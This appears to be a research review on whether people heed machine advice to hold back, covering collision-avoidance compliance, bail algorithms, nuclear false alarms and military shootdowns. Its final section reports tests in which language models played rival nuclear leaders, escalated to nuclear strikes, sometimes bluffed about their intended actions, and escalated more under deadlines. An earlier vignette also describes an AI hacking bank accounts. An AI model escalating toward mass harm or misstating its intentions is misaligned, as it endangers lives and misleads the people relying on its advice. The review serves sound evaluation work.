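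Another study compared a storm with a 1% chance of killing 100 million people to one with a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected deaths are almost the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously about the unlikely storm than about the likely one. Caviola and colleagues also surveyed 500 AI researchers, who worried more about criticism for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk than for warning of a likely, moderate one.

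Their worry is realistic, because people tend to judge a decision by its outcome, and someone who correctly estimates a 5% risk will see nothing happen 19 times out of 20. In one of the studies, even judges and lawyers considered a warning less justified when the danger did not materialise. People were more reluctant to warn when they were alone or had no objective evidence. An officer who suspects that an alert is false, while every instrument shows an attack, would be both alone and without objective evidence.

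An AI has no career to lose, so it could readily report a 5% chance of error, but people still blame AI systems. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They blamed the AI more than the user and thought it was better able to foresee the harm. Because that AI chose and carried out the crime itself, an adviser that leaves the decision to a human would probably be blamed less.

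Any damage to reputation would fall on the people around the AI. Its makers might train it not to mention unlikely dangers so that customers would not find it alarmist, and they would have some reason to, because people learn to ignore a machine that often gives false alarms. An officer who took the AI's warning to a superior would also put their own reputation at risk. But the officer would not be the first to raise the concern, and Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more willing to warn when someone else already has. If a warning from an AI has the same effect, its main benefit could be making it easier for a doubtful officer to speak up, though nobody has tested this.

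### Imagined choices and real deadlines

Vignettes are better evidence of how people assign blame than of how they act. Like participants in these studies, real jurors learn about a case afterwards from other people's descriptions and have time to think, although jurors also hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another. Participants have less in common with a commander in an alert, who is frightened and has only minutes to decide.

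People's answers to vignettes are not always consistent. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients trusted a doctor working alone the most, but preferred decisions that the doctor made with the help of a conventional risk score. What people say and what they do can differ even more, as with the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and then said that they would have wanted confirmation.

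*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment with real weather warnings. People did more to protect themselves when the warning came closer to the event, but describing the likely damage made no difference. The researchers infer that fear of an imminent threat is an important motive. People reading a vignette at home feel little of that fear, so vignette studies may underestimate how strongly people follow the more severe of two conflicting warnings in a real emergency. If officers think of launching as a way to protect their country, a missile due in 15 minutes would make it even harder for them to accept an AI's reassurance.

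## Records of warning and advice systems in use

Pilots and court officials who use warning and advice systems at work face real consequences, whereas participants in most experiments lose little by being wrong. Records of these systems show what people did, but seldom why they did it or what would have happened if they had acted differently.

### How a collision-avoidance system gives an order

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, tracks their replies, and projects whether any will become a collision threat (Chludzinski, 2011). If so, it tells the pilot to change the aircraft's vertical movement. TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so its instructions can contradict a controller's.

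*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018) describes a system that warns pilots in two stages. A traffic alert prompts them to look for the other aircraft. If the threat continues, the system issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The system is timed on the assumption that pilots will begin the manoeuvre within five seconds.

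A TCAS resolution advisory (RA) is close to an order, despite its name. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* calls an immediate and correct response essential. International rules allow pilots to disregard an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. US crews may also disregard one if they can definitely see the other aircraft and stay clear of it.

### How often pilots obey

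*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examines 1,176 orders that lasted at least eight seconds, taken from a year of radar recordings of the busiest European airspace. By the industry's published standard, pilots were following 38% of them correctly after eight seconds. That standard is harsh, because a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react may not have time to reach the required speed. By a second method, which allows for reaction time and the limits of the aircraft, the figure was 55%.

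The counts from the second method differ greatly between orders to climb or descend and orders to level off (stop climbing or descending).

| Response after eight seconds | Climb or descend (270 orders) | Level off (624 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 31% | 65% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No response | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 0% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% |

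TCAS typically orders pilots to level off when their aircraft is climbing or descending fast toward an altitude where they already plan to level off. Many of these pilots were about to do what the system ordered anyway. So although this order is the closest TCAS comes to advice to hold back, pilots' responses to it may not show that they are readier to stop a manoeuvre than to start one.

Londner and Moss studied a much larger sample of 80,955 US encounters, recorded between 2008 and 2016, in which the first order was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft was moving in the ordered direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. Even by this lenient standard, pilots complied in only 56% of encounters, and in 29% of those where the order reversed the aircraft's current direction. The rate in the remaining encounters, calculated from their figures,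 was about 71%.

That gap is partly an artefact, because an aircraft that is already descending meets the standard for an order to descend even if the pilot does nothing. The effect is extreme when two aircraft are approaching parallel runways. When they were less than a nautical mile apart and the aircraft receiving the order was descending at 500 to 1,000 feet per minute, over 99.9% met the standard for an order to descend, but only 4% met it for an order to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

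Data from aircraft in nearly level flight better show how many pilots changed course because of the order. When TCAS told these pilots to climb, and they were not approaching parallel runways, 70% complied if the other aircraft was two to three nautical miles away, 57% at one to two miles, and 39% at less than one mile. Londner and Moss suggest that pilots are more likely to have seen the other aircraft in the closest encounters, which tend to happen at low altitude.

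### Trusting their eyes over the machine

Radar does not record what a pilot saw or thought, so *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) drew on an online survey that received 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, published both it and the radar study. Pilots gave 131 reasons for not following an order. In 45% of these, the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. In another 15%, the order ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was too close to the ground. Distrust of the system accounted for fewer than 5% of the reasons, and a contradictory instruction from a controller for about 4%.

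So most of these pilots thought they had better evidence in this particular case, not that the machine was generally unreliable. They resemble the Australian trainee officers who watched a stranger on video and seem to have ignored the AI's labels. The survey is weak evidence of motives, though, because it relied on volunteers recalling events from up to five years earlier, and pilots may be reluctant to admit that they distrust equipment they are required to obey.

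From the survey, EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots fail to follow about 11% of orders, far fewer than the radar data suggest. In the radar study, about 10% of pilots did nothing or moved the wrong way, and 31% responded too weakly. The survey and radar results may be compatible, because pilots who responded too weakly may well remember having obeyed.

A crew that can see another aircraft may not know where it will go. EUROCONTROL describes one crew that kept descending toward an aircraft they could see, which then turned and descended toward them. Another crew ignored an order to descend because the other aircraft was climbing from below and they believed descending would make a collision more likely.

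Some pilots who appeared to disobey TCAS had misunderstood it. An earlier version often gave the spoken order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but many pilots climbed or descended faster. The current version says "Level off, level off" instead. Its designers also allowed for pilots not following the advice, so the system can detect when a pilot is not following its order and reverse the order given to the other aircraft.

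### Whether ignoring an order is a mistake

Most orders are probably unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of orders came when the aircraft were already a safe 500 feet apart vertically. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. A pilot who ignored such an order would usually have been right that there was no danger.

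Pilots still have good reason to follow orders, because a needless climb usually does little harm and a collision may kill hundreds of people. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, a pilot should climb whenever the order has more than about a 0.01% chance of preventing one. By that measure, pilots should follow the orders even if 99 out of 100 turn out to be unnecessary.

The European data suggest that following TCAS orders helps. In close encounters where TCAS ordered a climb or descent, the aircraft passed each other with an average vertical separation of 459 feet in the 7 cases where the pilot followed the order and 281 feet in the 26 cases where the pilot did not respond. These samples are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways. Michalski and Drozdowski also left out any encounter that ended with at least 1,000 feet of vertical separation, which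 may have excluded some of the most successful responses.

EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious incidents in which aircraft came too close together. Crews had failed to follow TCAS instructions in two of the seven most severe, and only luck prevented a collision in both.

Using an average compliance rate can lead to an underestimate of collision risk. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters twice, once with every pilot equally likely to obey the system's advice and once with a probability that depended on the situation, as it does in the radar data. The average probability was the same, but the first simulation underestimated the risk of collision. That could happen only if pilots were less likely to obey in the encounters where obeying would have helped most.

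Pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey had not followed about a third of the orders they recalled receiving below 3,000 feet, compared with 9% of those higher up. Some had good reason, because the ground was close. After a fatal collision near Washington in January 2025, NASA researchers asked pilots about allowing a newer system to give orders at lower altitudes than it now does. *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* (Rorie and Sadler, 2026) reports that the pilots unanimously approved, provided that unnecessary alerts did not increase significantly. More orders at these altitudes would help only if pilots followed them more often than they do now.

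### Risk scores in criminal courts

US courts use algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The algorithms use recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. Judges can see these facts too, along with others the algorithms do not use, such as signs of remorse.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that these tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who received the algorithm's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates were about the same as those of judges who received no recommendations.

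A 70% compliance rate is weak evidence of the algorithm's influence, because the court judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. A separate analysis by some of the same researchers found that the algorithm's recommendations were less accurate than the judges' own decisions and unnecessarily harsh, so following them more often could have made decisions worse. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the judges gave good advice too little weight.

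Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of excessive reliance on the algorithms. In a study of sentencing in Virginia, the recommendations lost influence over time. If automation bias grows as people get used to a system, that influence should have increased.

### Whether bail judges' overrides were right

Researchers studying whether overriding an algorithm improves bail decisions can see whether released defendants offend, but not whether detained defendants would have offended if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) overcomes this problem using 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States.

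The city assigned cases to bail judges almost at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The most lenient released nearly everyone with a low risk score, so their cases show roughly how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues could then compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, for example comparing a judge who released 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who merely preferred to release more people would do no worse than the algorithm.

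On average, the bail judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm outperformed 90% of the judges and did worse than the other 10%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful bail judges had about as much experience as the rest and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. They became more likely to detain people with low risk scores after another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

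Doctors' departures from standard advice can be just as poor. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences between patients did not justify most of the departures, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. However, a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues found that physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. As with machine warnings, professionals using written guidelines must decide when their knowledge of a case should outweigh a general rule.

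These results support cautiously trusting a well-tested adviser by default, but they do not show that officers should defer to an AI in a nuclear alert. The bail algorithm had been tested on local defendants and updated several times, and no AI has a comparable record with real attacks.

### Advice to detain and advice to release

The bail data also include both advice to act (detain someone, the drastic step) and advice to hold back (release them). Judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain but only 12% of recommendations to release.

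The law directed them to release most defendants, and 83% went free, so this pattern may not reflect a strong preference for advice to hold back. If they had ignored the algorithm and released 83% of each group, they would have overridden 83% of the recommendations to detain and 17% of those to release. They overrode both kinds less often than that, which could mean that the advice influenced them or only that their own assessments of risk overlapped with the algorithm's.

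Comparing defendants just above and just below the algorithm's cut-off gives better evidence of its influence. The two groups are similar, but the algorithm recommends detaining those above the cut-off and releasing those below it. The release rate was nearly 14 percentage points lower just above the cut-off, so advice to detain changed some decisions, although most defendants in that group were still released. The displayed risk score also rose from 5 to 6 at the cut-off, so the recommendation may not explain the whole difference.

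Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* is a more direct test of advice to hold back. Bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases and not in others, which created a natural experiment. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright thinks the recommendations may have worked partly by making mistakes less damaging to the judges themselves, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

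The bail findings are some of the best evidence from real decisions that people heed a machine's advice to hold back. They also fit the mock-jury studies, in which people blamed a radiologist less for missing an illness when an AI had missed it too. An officer who doubted a missile alert might find it easier to hold back if an AI had called the alert false. But judges who released a defendant were following the law's usual preference for release, whereas an officer who dismissed an alert because of an AI might be departing from procedure. In addition, the effect appeared in borderline cases, and an alert confirmed by both satellites and radar would not be one.

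### Frequent decisions and rare ones

Using an adviser often does not always teach people how far to trust it. The bail judges averaged about 610 cases each over three and a half years, yet most of them still did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. One reason may be that a judge can find out that a released defendant committed a crime, but never that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble.

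Pilots get much less practice with TCAS orders. One European airline recorded one order per 6,500 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Their trust must come mostly from training, rules and other people's experience. Nearly 90% of the pilots in EUROCONTROL's survey took a test on TCAS at least once a year. Of those describing an order they had followed, 46% said the test was announced in advance in their simulator sessions, compared with 59% of those describing an order they had not followed. Surprise tests may prepare pilots better, or airlines that use them may train better in other ways.

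Airlines can learn from many more cases than any one pilot can. IATA planned to add measures of TCAS compliance to its shared data system in 2025 for participating airlines. Nuclear forces could keep a similar record of an AI's advice, but it would include false alerts and no real attacks, a gap like the one in the bail data.

Compliance with TCAS is a sobering benchmark for an AI that contradicts a missile alert. Pilots fully follow only about half of its orders, even though they have a clear rule to obey it, train regularly, lose little by making the manoeuvre and have their own lives at stake. They most often disobey because they can see the other aircraft. A missile officer cannot see the threat, but may trust a satellite and a radar that agree as much as a pilot trusts their own eyes.

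## Accidents and near misses in which sources disagreed

Officials have closely investigated a few nuclear false alarms, though nuclear forces have nothing like the radar recordings that show how often pilots obey a collision warning. Investigators have also reconstructed several fatal accidents in which a crew's sources contradicted one another.

### A display that the sensors did not support

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that the count quickly jumped to 200. Six minutes after the first display, the screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's command centre began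 to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly landed.

Officers at the command posts could check the analysis they received from NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, against some data that came to them directly from satellites and radars. Only the analysis showed an attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that all the command posts decided within minutes that NORAD's analysis was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real launch, and the analysis showed different attacks at different command posts. A faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment had been replacing zeros with 2s at random.

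The officers took precautions anyway. Within two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, and later Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes. When the fault recurred on 6 June, SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end the alert, even though NORAD had immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that operators gave a lot of weight to random numbers despite having the sensor data, and that they too readily followed checklists over their own judgement.

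That describes the officers' actions better than their beliefs. According to Brown, they knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, and SAC took such steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous. Starting engines does little harm and is easy to undo, while bombers caught on the ground are lost, so even a small chance of attack can justify it. An adviser who convinced SAC that the alarm was probably false would not have changed that decision. SAC had instructed its duty officer to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. After the incident, it changed the rule so that the officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data first.

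Disbelief was also easier in June 1980 than it would be for officers hearing from Sankaran's algorithm, because the satellite and radar data supported restraint. A false alarm on 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had mistakenly put a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, which sent the data across the command network. The numbers would therefore have followed a plausible pattern, and agreement between command posts would not have confirmed an attack, since all their data came from one tape.

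Accounts differ on how much people believed this warning. The National Security Archive reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded an attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes some scepticism from the start, because tensions with the Soviet Union were low. In both accounts, the alarm lasted long enough to be frightening, and officers had a reason to doubt it because the radars detected no missiles.

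American officers were used to dismissing alarms. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. Only four alarms in that period led to a conference with more senior officials. Repeated false alarms can lead officers to ignore a real one, which Brown told Carter he was determined to prevent. The senators asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data.

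### Five missiles

In September 1983, the Soviet warning system showed Petrov five US missiles that would land within perhaps 20 minutes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Its satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov later said the satellites had reported the attack "with the highest degree of certainty", but he told his superiors that the alarm was false.

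His best-known reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. In later interviews, he also said that he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon.

The small number of missiles could have been strong evidence of a false alarm. In the earlier invented example, an alarm makes an attack 83% likely. If half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer but only one in 100 real attacks does, seeing five missiles cuts that probability to 9%. However, Brookings points out that another officer might have taken five missiles for an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. If a quarter of real attacks began with five missiles or fewer, the probability would still be 71%. Petrov's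 argument therefore depended on a belief about American strategy that he could not check using the warning system.

Sankaran also quotes Petrov as saying that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. That is a reason to demand more certainty, but it is not evidence that the alarm was false. Petrov's account mixes his fear of the consequences with his evidence about the alarm, as people under pressure probably do. His job was to report on the warning, not to order a launch, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had called it genuine.

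Two months later, the US Air Force general Leonard Perroots showed restraint with even less information. Parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, and Perroots recommended against raising US readiness in response. Sankaran quotes a declassified report in which a presidential advisory board called the recommendation "made in ignorance" and the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Brookings writes that Perroots realised what was happening, but the board's account is better evidence because it comes from an official investigation. Perroots chose well, but his choice is not an example of weighing conflicting evidence correctly.

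### What the Vincennes displayed

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and can guide missiles to them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, and that the crew did not seem to recognise this information. If that were right, the crew would have fired despite correct information from Aegis that favoured restraint.

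*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), the official report, supports only part of this account. Aegis showed the aircraft climbing but did not identify it as civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew had to infer the aircraft's type from its altitude, speed, course and signals.

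One of those signals came from the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code. Both military and civilian aircraft use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The investigators compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew had told the captain, William Rogers.

| | Data recorded by Aegis | Reports to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at firing | Descending |
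| Speed | Roughly steady at about 380 knots in the last minute | Increasing |
| Transponder | Mode III only | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | Not identified | F-14 |

The Mode II code came from a separate instrument on the ship. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by military aircraft. The instrument did not follow the airliner automatically, so it kept receiving signals from the airfield, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew believed this false sign of a fighter over another instrument's data, which fitted an airliner.

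After that, they interpreted new information to fit what they already believed. A petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air defence passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them", he told investigators. A medical team suggested that stress had led the petty officer to unconsciously distort the data so that it matched the attack he expected. Investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

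Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. The aircraft was heading toward his ship from an airfield that fighters used. Its crew did not answer repeated radio warnings, and he had received intelligence about a possible attack that weekend. He had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, but he waited until it was about ten miles away because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. The missing signal delayed the attack on the airliner by about two minutes, but it did not rule out an F-14, which could fly with its radar off.

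At least two officers suspected that the aircraft was an airliner. One on the *Vincennes* stood up and told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that the commander of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, also judged it to be an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its superior radar, had better information.

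The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on Aegis data. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been decisive. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft already counted as a possible enemy and could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Under standing instructions, crews had to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the crew were treating the flight as hostile before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crist ordered those instructions corrected.

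This is the closest known case to people overruling a machine's evidence for restraint, although they overlooked the evidence rather than overruling it. Neither Rogers nor his adviser compared the altitude on the console with the spoken reports and chose to believe the reports. The altitude appeared only as a number on individual consoles, and the large screens Rogers was watching could not show it. Aegis also did not recommend holding fire. The case therefore doesn't show how a captain would respond to an AI that told him plainly that the aircraft was climbing and was probably an airliner.

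### Patriot crews and a wrong classification

The US Army's Patriot system works much like Aegis. It tracks aircraft and missiles and can classify them automatically. In its most automatic mode, it can fire unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

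One of the aircraft shot down was a British Tornado. The British inquiry found that Patriot had classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification query, which seemed to confirm the classification. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and little evidence that the classification was wrong.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the Patriot errors partly to how the Army used the system. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default. Critics found that training relied on rote drills instead of teaching crews to exercise judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target, so requiring human approval did not prevent those errors.

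The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors helped identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the identification equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues therefore contrast an Army biased toward the machine with a Navy biased toward people. Yet the same manual told sailors that they must assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. An Army crew that ran out of time would also treat the contact as a threat.

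The Patriot crews believed a machine that wrongly indicated a threat, and the *Vincennes* crew failed to use machine data suggesting there was no threat, but both fired. That similarity may matter as much as the difference in trust. Skitka's students had a similar default toward action in the reactor scenario. An AI advising restraint would have to overcome this default as well as any distrust of machines.

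### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on converging paths at the same altitude over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the climb command, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near Überlingen about half a minute after the TCAS commands, and all 71 people on board died.

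The crew's decision to follow the controller was understandable. Pilots were used to obeying controllers, the crew had already begun to descend, and the written guidance did not make clear whether the controller or TCAS took precedence. The controller repeated his instruction and told them where the other aircraft was, although he said it was on their right when it was on their left. The crew could not know that the Boeing was also descending, or that the controller did not know about the TCAS orders.

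After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets rules for air travel, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS order even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre opposite to the order. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop trying to direct that aircraft until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

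The rule makes sense because TCAS coordinates its orders. When it directs one aircraft to climb, it directs the other to descend, so a pilot who follows their own judgement or a controller's instead can defeat both manoeuvres. The rule also spares crews from deciding within seconds which source is more reliable. The compliance rates show that pilots do not always obey it, but those in EUROCONTROL's survey seldom gave a controller's conflicting instruction as their reason.

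A similar rule for missile alerts would be much harder to justify, because no AI has a record like TCAS's, and acting on a false alert could do far more harm than a needless climb.

### Memory, hindsight and missing cases

Witnesses can be sincerely wrong about what a machine displayed. Several of the *Vincennes* crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet when the ship fired. According to the data tapes, it passed that altitude only after the missiles had hit it, as it fell toward the sea. The first official account repeated the mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially described the aircraft as diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Petrov's story rests largely on his own recollections, and no tapes have been published to check them against.

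The recordings don't fully explain the reports that the airliner was descending. Cox attributes these reports to a change in the number the computer had given the airliner. In his account, Rogers asked about the old number, which by then belonged to a US Navy jet that really was descending. Fogarty found no such mix-up in the data. But according to the investigation's own timeline, an operator briefly looked up the old number and found an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The *Vincennes* later reported its target's speed as 445 knots, so Cox's explanation may account for at least some of the confusion.

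Knowing how a case ended also distorts judgements of the people in it. If the missiles on Petrov's screen had been real, historians might describe his reliance on gut feeling as a disastrous failure to follow procedure. The adviser who accepted his team's reports without checking them might have received praise for acting quickly if an F-14 had attacked the *Vincennes*.

Investigators also rarely study the occasions when a bad habit causes no harm. In January 2001, 17 months before the Überlingen collision, a Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction instead of their TCAS advisory and narrowly missed another of the airline's aircraft. Other crews had probably done the same without coming close enough to another aircraft to prompt an investigation. In the month before the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian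 military aircraft and two to airliners. None of these led to a shootdown, and nobody counted how often a crew had misread an altitude or an adviser had passed on a report without checking it.

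## Tests of the AI advisers themselves

The *Vincennes* had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing. Officers with an AI adviser could not assume its advice was equally sound, so how far they should heed its calls for caution depends on how it behaves. Researchers have begun to test this with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In realistic scenarios, the models very rarely recommend using nuclear weapons, but their advice changes a great deal with their instructions, deadlines and the language they reason in.

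### Nuclear crises played by AI models

In the best-known test, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic pressure and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Territory shifted toward the side that took the more escalatory action, and a big enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming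 one to three steps more extreme.

Payne reports that in 95% of the games (20 of 21), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Payne gives the same figure for games in which at least one side reached a band of actions labelled "tactical use". King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first figure in its headline but also quotes Payne giving the second, which may be why some press reports describe nuclear strikes.

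The second figure also covers more than strikes. The band starts with a limited nuclear strike, but two of the steps above that are only threats, one to destroy major cities and the other a final warning. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat in a game that had not crossed the threshold of nuclear use. If these were three separate games and none led to a strike, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, included strikes.

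All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's less extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 7% of moves.

The rules make these results less surprising. A side that made a concession would usually lose territory, and the score did not count the dead. The instructions also pushed the models toward escalation. In one scenario, they were told that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The games therefore show that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards it. That is worrying, but the games provide little evidence of what a model would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

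The effect of deadlines is more relevant to a missile alert. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical-use band in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline games had different scenarios, some of which threatened the survival of the state, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference. But a real alert would involve both a deadline and a threat to survival. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

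In one game, according to intelligence reports, the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike. Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. This was close to the doubt that Sankaran wanted an algorithm to raise. Claude later escalated and won. In the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of one game.

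### Advising a leader

Playing a leader differs from advising one. Payne's models had to act out a personality, such as that of an "unpredictable" premier, and beat an opponent. They also bluffed, which can help a player but would make an adviser unreliable. Unlike a player, an adviser doesn't have to choose a move and can just estimate how likely an attack is.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in a role closer to an adviser's. The models recommended a course of action to a state in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation in a crisis, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times.

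Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8–22% of answers depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but in only 58% of its answers. It also recommended nuclear use most often, so the model that is most restrained on average can also be the most likely to give the worst advice.

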